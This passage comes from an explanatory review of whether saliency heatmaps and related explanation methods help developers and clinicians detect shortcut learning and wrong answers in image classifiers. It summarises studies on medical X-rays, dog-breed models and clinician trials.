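The highlighted token is also only part of the shortcut. On average, about 36 of a map's 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. To make the token stand out, Zech and colleagues subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and then the map's average, which removes evidence spread evenly over the X-ray. Someone who saw only the final heatmap might cover the token and think the problem was solved, although the model could still identify the hospital from most of the X-ray.

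Another network could tell without error on the test set whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, with air appearing white, but Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. The inversion affected the whole image, so there was no particular location for a heatmap to mark.

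### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a shortcut in the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds.

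To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. If the answer changed to the class linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time, the model counted as relying on the shortcut. A model counted as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They tested heatmaps from input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. None of these is a class activation method, so the results are only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

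When the tag was in the picture, heatmaps of the models that relied on it usually marked it. Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM) to measure how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For bone age, heatmaps of the models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but those of normal models still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dog breeds, the two models' heatmaps were hard to tell apart. With input gradients, the normal model's maps scored 0.76 and the shortcut model's 0.71. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. Normal models' heatmaps may mark the tag because it has sharp edges, which gradient maps tend to pick out in any model.

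Heatmaps couldn't highlight the tag in pictures that didn't contain it, and a developer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at such pictures. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user has defined, and a method that shows the training pictures with the most influence on an answer. These are the median ratings:

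| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Participants who saw heatmaps typically rated that model 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 without explanations. The heatmaps made the typical participant less enthusiastic about the model but did not lead them to conclude that anything was wrong.

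Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model being explained relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

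On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, the second classifier was right for 79.9% of the heatmaps when the shortcut was a small square, 83.1% when it was a stripe and 71.7% when it was noise over the whole picture. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was higher, between 83.7% and 90.1%, for pictures from the planted class without the shortcut. The shortcut can therefore leave traces in a heatmap even when it isn't in the picture. But the second classifier needed 140 models already known to be good or bad, which a developer with one suspicious model doesn't have. The test pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

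Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the use of structural similarity. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had reported similarities close to zero for pairs of random images. The measure evidently depends heavily on how researchers prepare the maps, so comparisons within one experiment matter more than the exact values.

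### Trust in right and wrong answers

Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two models. They showed 54 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers explanations for the same picture from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, the weaker network. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores meant VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

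The workers preferred the better network, but most of this preference already appeared with guided backpropagation, which uses no class activation map. The study didn't test the plain Grad-CAM heatmap. It also used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice a mistake.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) included cases where the model was wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, and tested Grad-CAM, BagNet and two methods that compare parts of a picture with examples from training. In one task, workers saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that workers couldn't rely on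 their own knowledge.

| | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: believed the answer | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet: believed the answer | 75.6% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM: picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet: picked the correct class | 45.6% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

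Workers who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps believed two thirds of the model's wrong answers about birds, nearly the same share as for its right answers. When the model was wrong and they had to choose among four classes, they did barely better than chance.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already assumes. They had no comparison group without explanations, because without class names such a group would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore shows that heatmaps failed to expose the errors, but not how much they increased belief, since workers may have assumed from the start that a computer is usually right.

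A heatmap is meant to explain the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so asking people to pick the correct class is also a demanding test. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked which class the model had chosen. On birds that the model got wrong, workers identified its choice 53.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 30.0% with BagNet. BagNet's result is surprising because its heatmaps are exact and the model chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Even when BagNet was right, workers identified its choice only 50.4% of the time. An exact heatmap can still be hard to read if the heatmaps for several classes look alike.

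Better localisation didn't help either. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM heatmap covered the object and how confident workers were in the answer. Workers still valued the explanations. They would prefer a model without them only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

The workers were not experts in birds or machine learning, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were far from real use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE must give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which opinions differ widely. This objection is about HIVE's tests of methods that compare parts of pictures, and matters little for the task of choosing between four heatmaps.

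### Clinicians and biased models

Clinicians have knowledge that crowd workers lack, so they might be better at spotting a suspicious highlight. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study assigned 226 participants to see a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. Some predictions came from models with a deliberate, systematic bias.

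Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without any AI. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show what the explanations added. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm, according to the published summary of the trial.

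This is stronger evidence than the crowd studies because the participants were trained, the assignment was random and the outcome was the diagnosis itself. But the participants read written cases rather than treating patients, and they were using the models for the first time. Training or long experience with one model might still help.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They conclude that heatmaps and similar methods more often improve clinicians' opinion of a system, while the effect on their decisions is less clear. It is unclear whether these explanations reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Several studies linked explanations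 based on similar cases or medical concepts to improvements in clinicians' opinions and performance.

In one study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad heatmaps. The predictions added 5.2 points, and the heatmaps added another 0.8, which could easily be chance in a group of this size.

Many of the studies are too small to settle the question. Ud Din and colleagues rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, however careful its design. They also excluded 90 papers at the last stage of their search because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

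Clinicians' trust is easier to measure than their decisions, but harder to interpret. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, another systematic review, covers seven studies of medical images. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, clinicians would have done better to ignore the biased models.

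### What the model saw in the bright region

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that a bright region leaves the reader to guess what the model responded to there. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and the heatmap is bright over the lower right lung. A doctor who sees a hazy patch there will probably assume that the model responded to it, but the model may have responded to the edge of a wire or the texture of the image instead. If the doctor sees nothing unusual there, the doctor might conclude from the same heatmap that the model has found something too subtle for the human eye.

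This could be one reason heatmaps failed to expose wrong answers in the studies by Kim and Jabbour. A biased model's heatmap may well fall on the lungs or heart, where a clinician expects to find disease.

The objection is weaker when the location itself is wrong. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray has no medical relevance, so it hardly matters whether the model responded to the token's shape or its brightness. This is the main argument for using heatmaps to audit models. Heatmaps can also help when the location is ambiguous. In the doctor and nurse classifier, the highlighted faces gave Selvaraju and colleagues an idea they could then check against the data.

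Heatmaps can also be defended as a way to direct attention. A radiologist who looks again at a highlighted area can judge the tissue without knowing which features the model used there. The relevant test for this purpose is how well the heatmap overlaps with radiologists' markings, and its performance should be compared with that of networks trained on locations.

Checking heatmaps for shortcuts suits a developer much better than a clinician with one patient. If a network relies on a hospital tag that appears on 5% of X-rays, a developer who reviews 400 heatmaps will see about 20 with the tag, and may notice that the same corner is bright in all of them. A clinician who reads ten X-rays a day will see the tag about once every two days, each time on a different patient.

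The developer can also check whether the network relies on the highlighted tag. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heatmaps of pictures that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class that it favours. The developer can then add the tag to X-rays without it and count how often the answer changes, or test the network at another hospital, as Zech and colleagues did. A clinician who sees a highlighted tag has no time for such experiments and has to decide whether to trust the answer. Ignoring the answer is sensible if the network relies on the tag, but if it doesn't, the clinician may discard a correct diagnosis.
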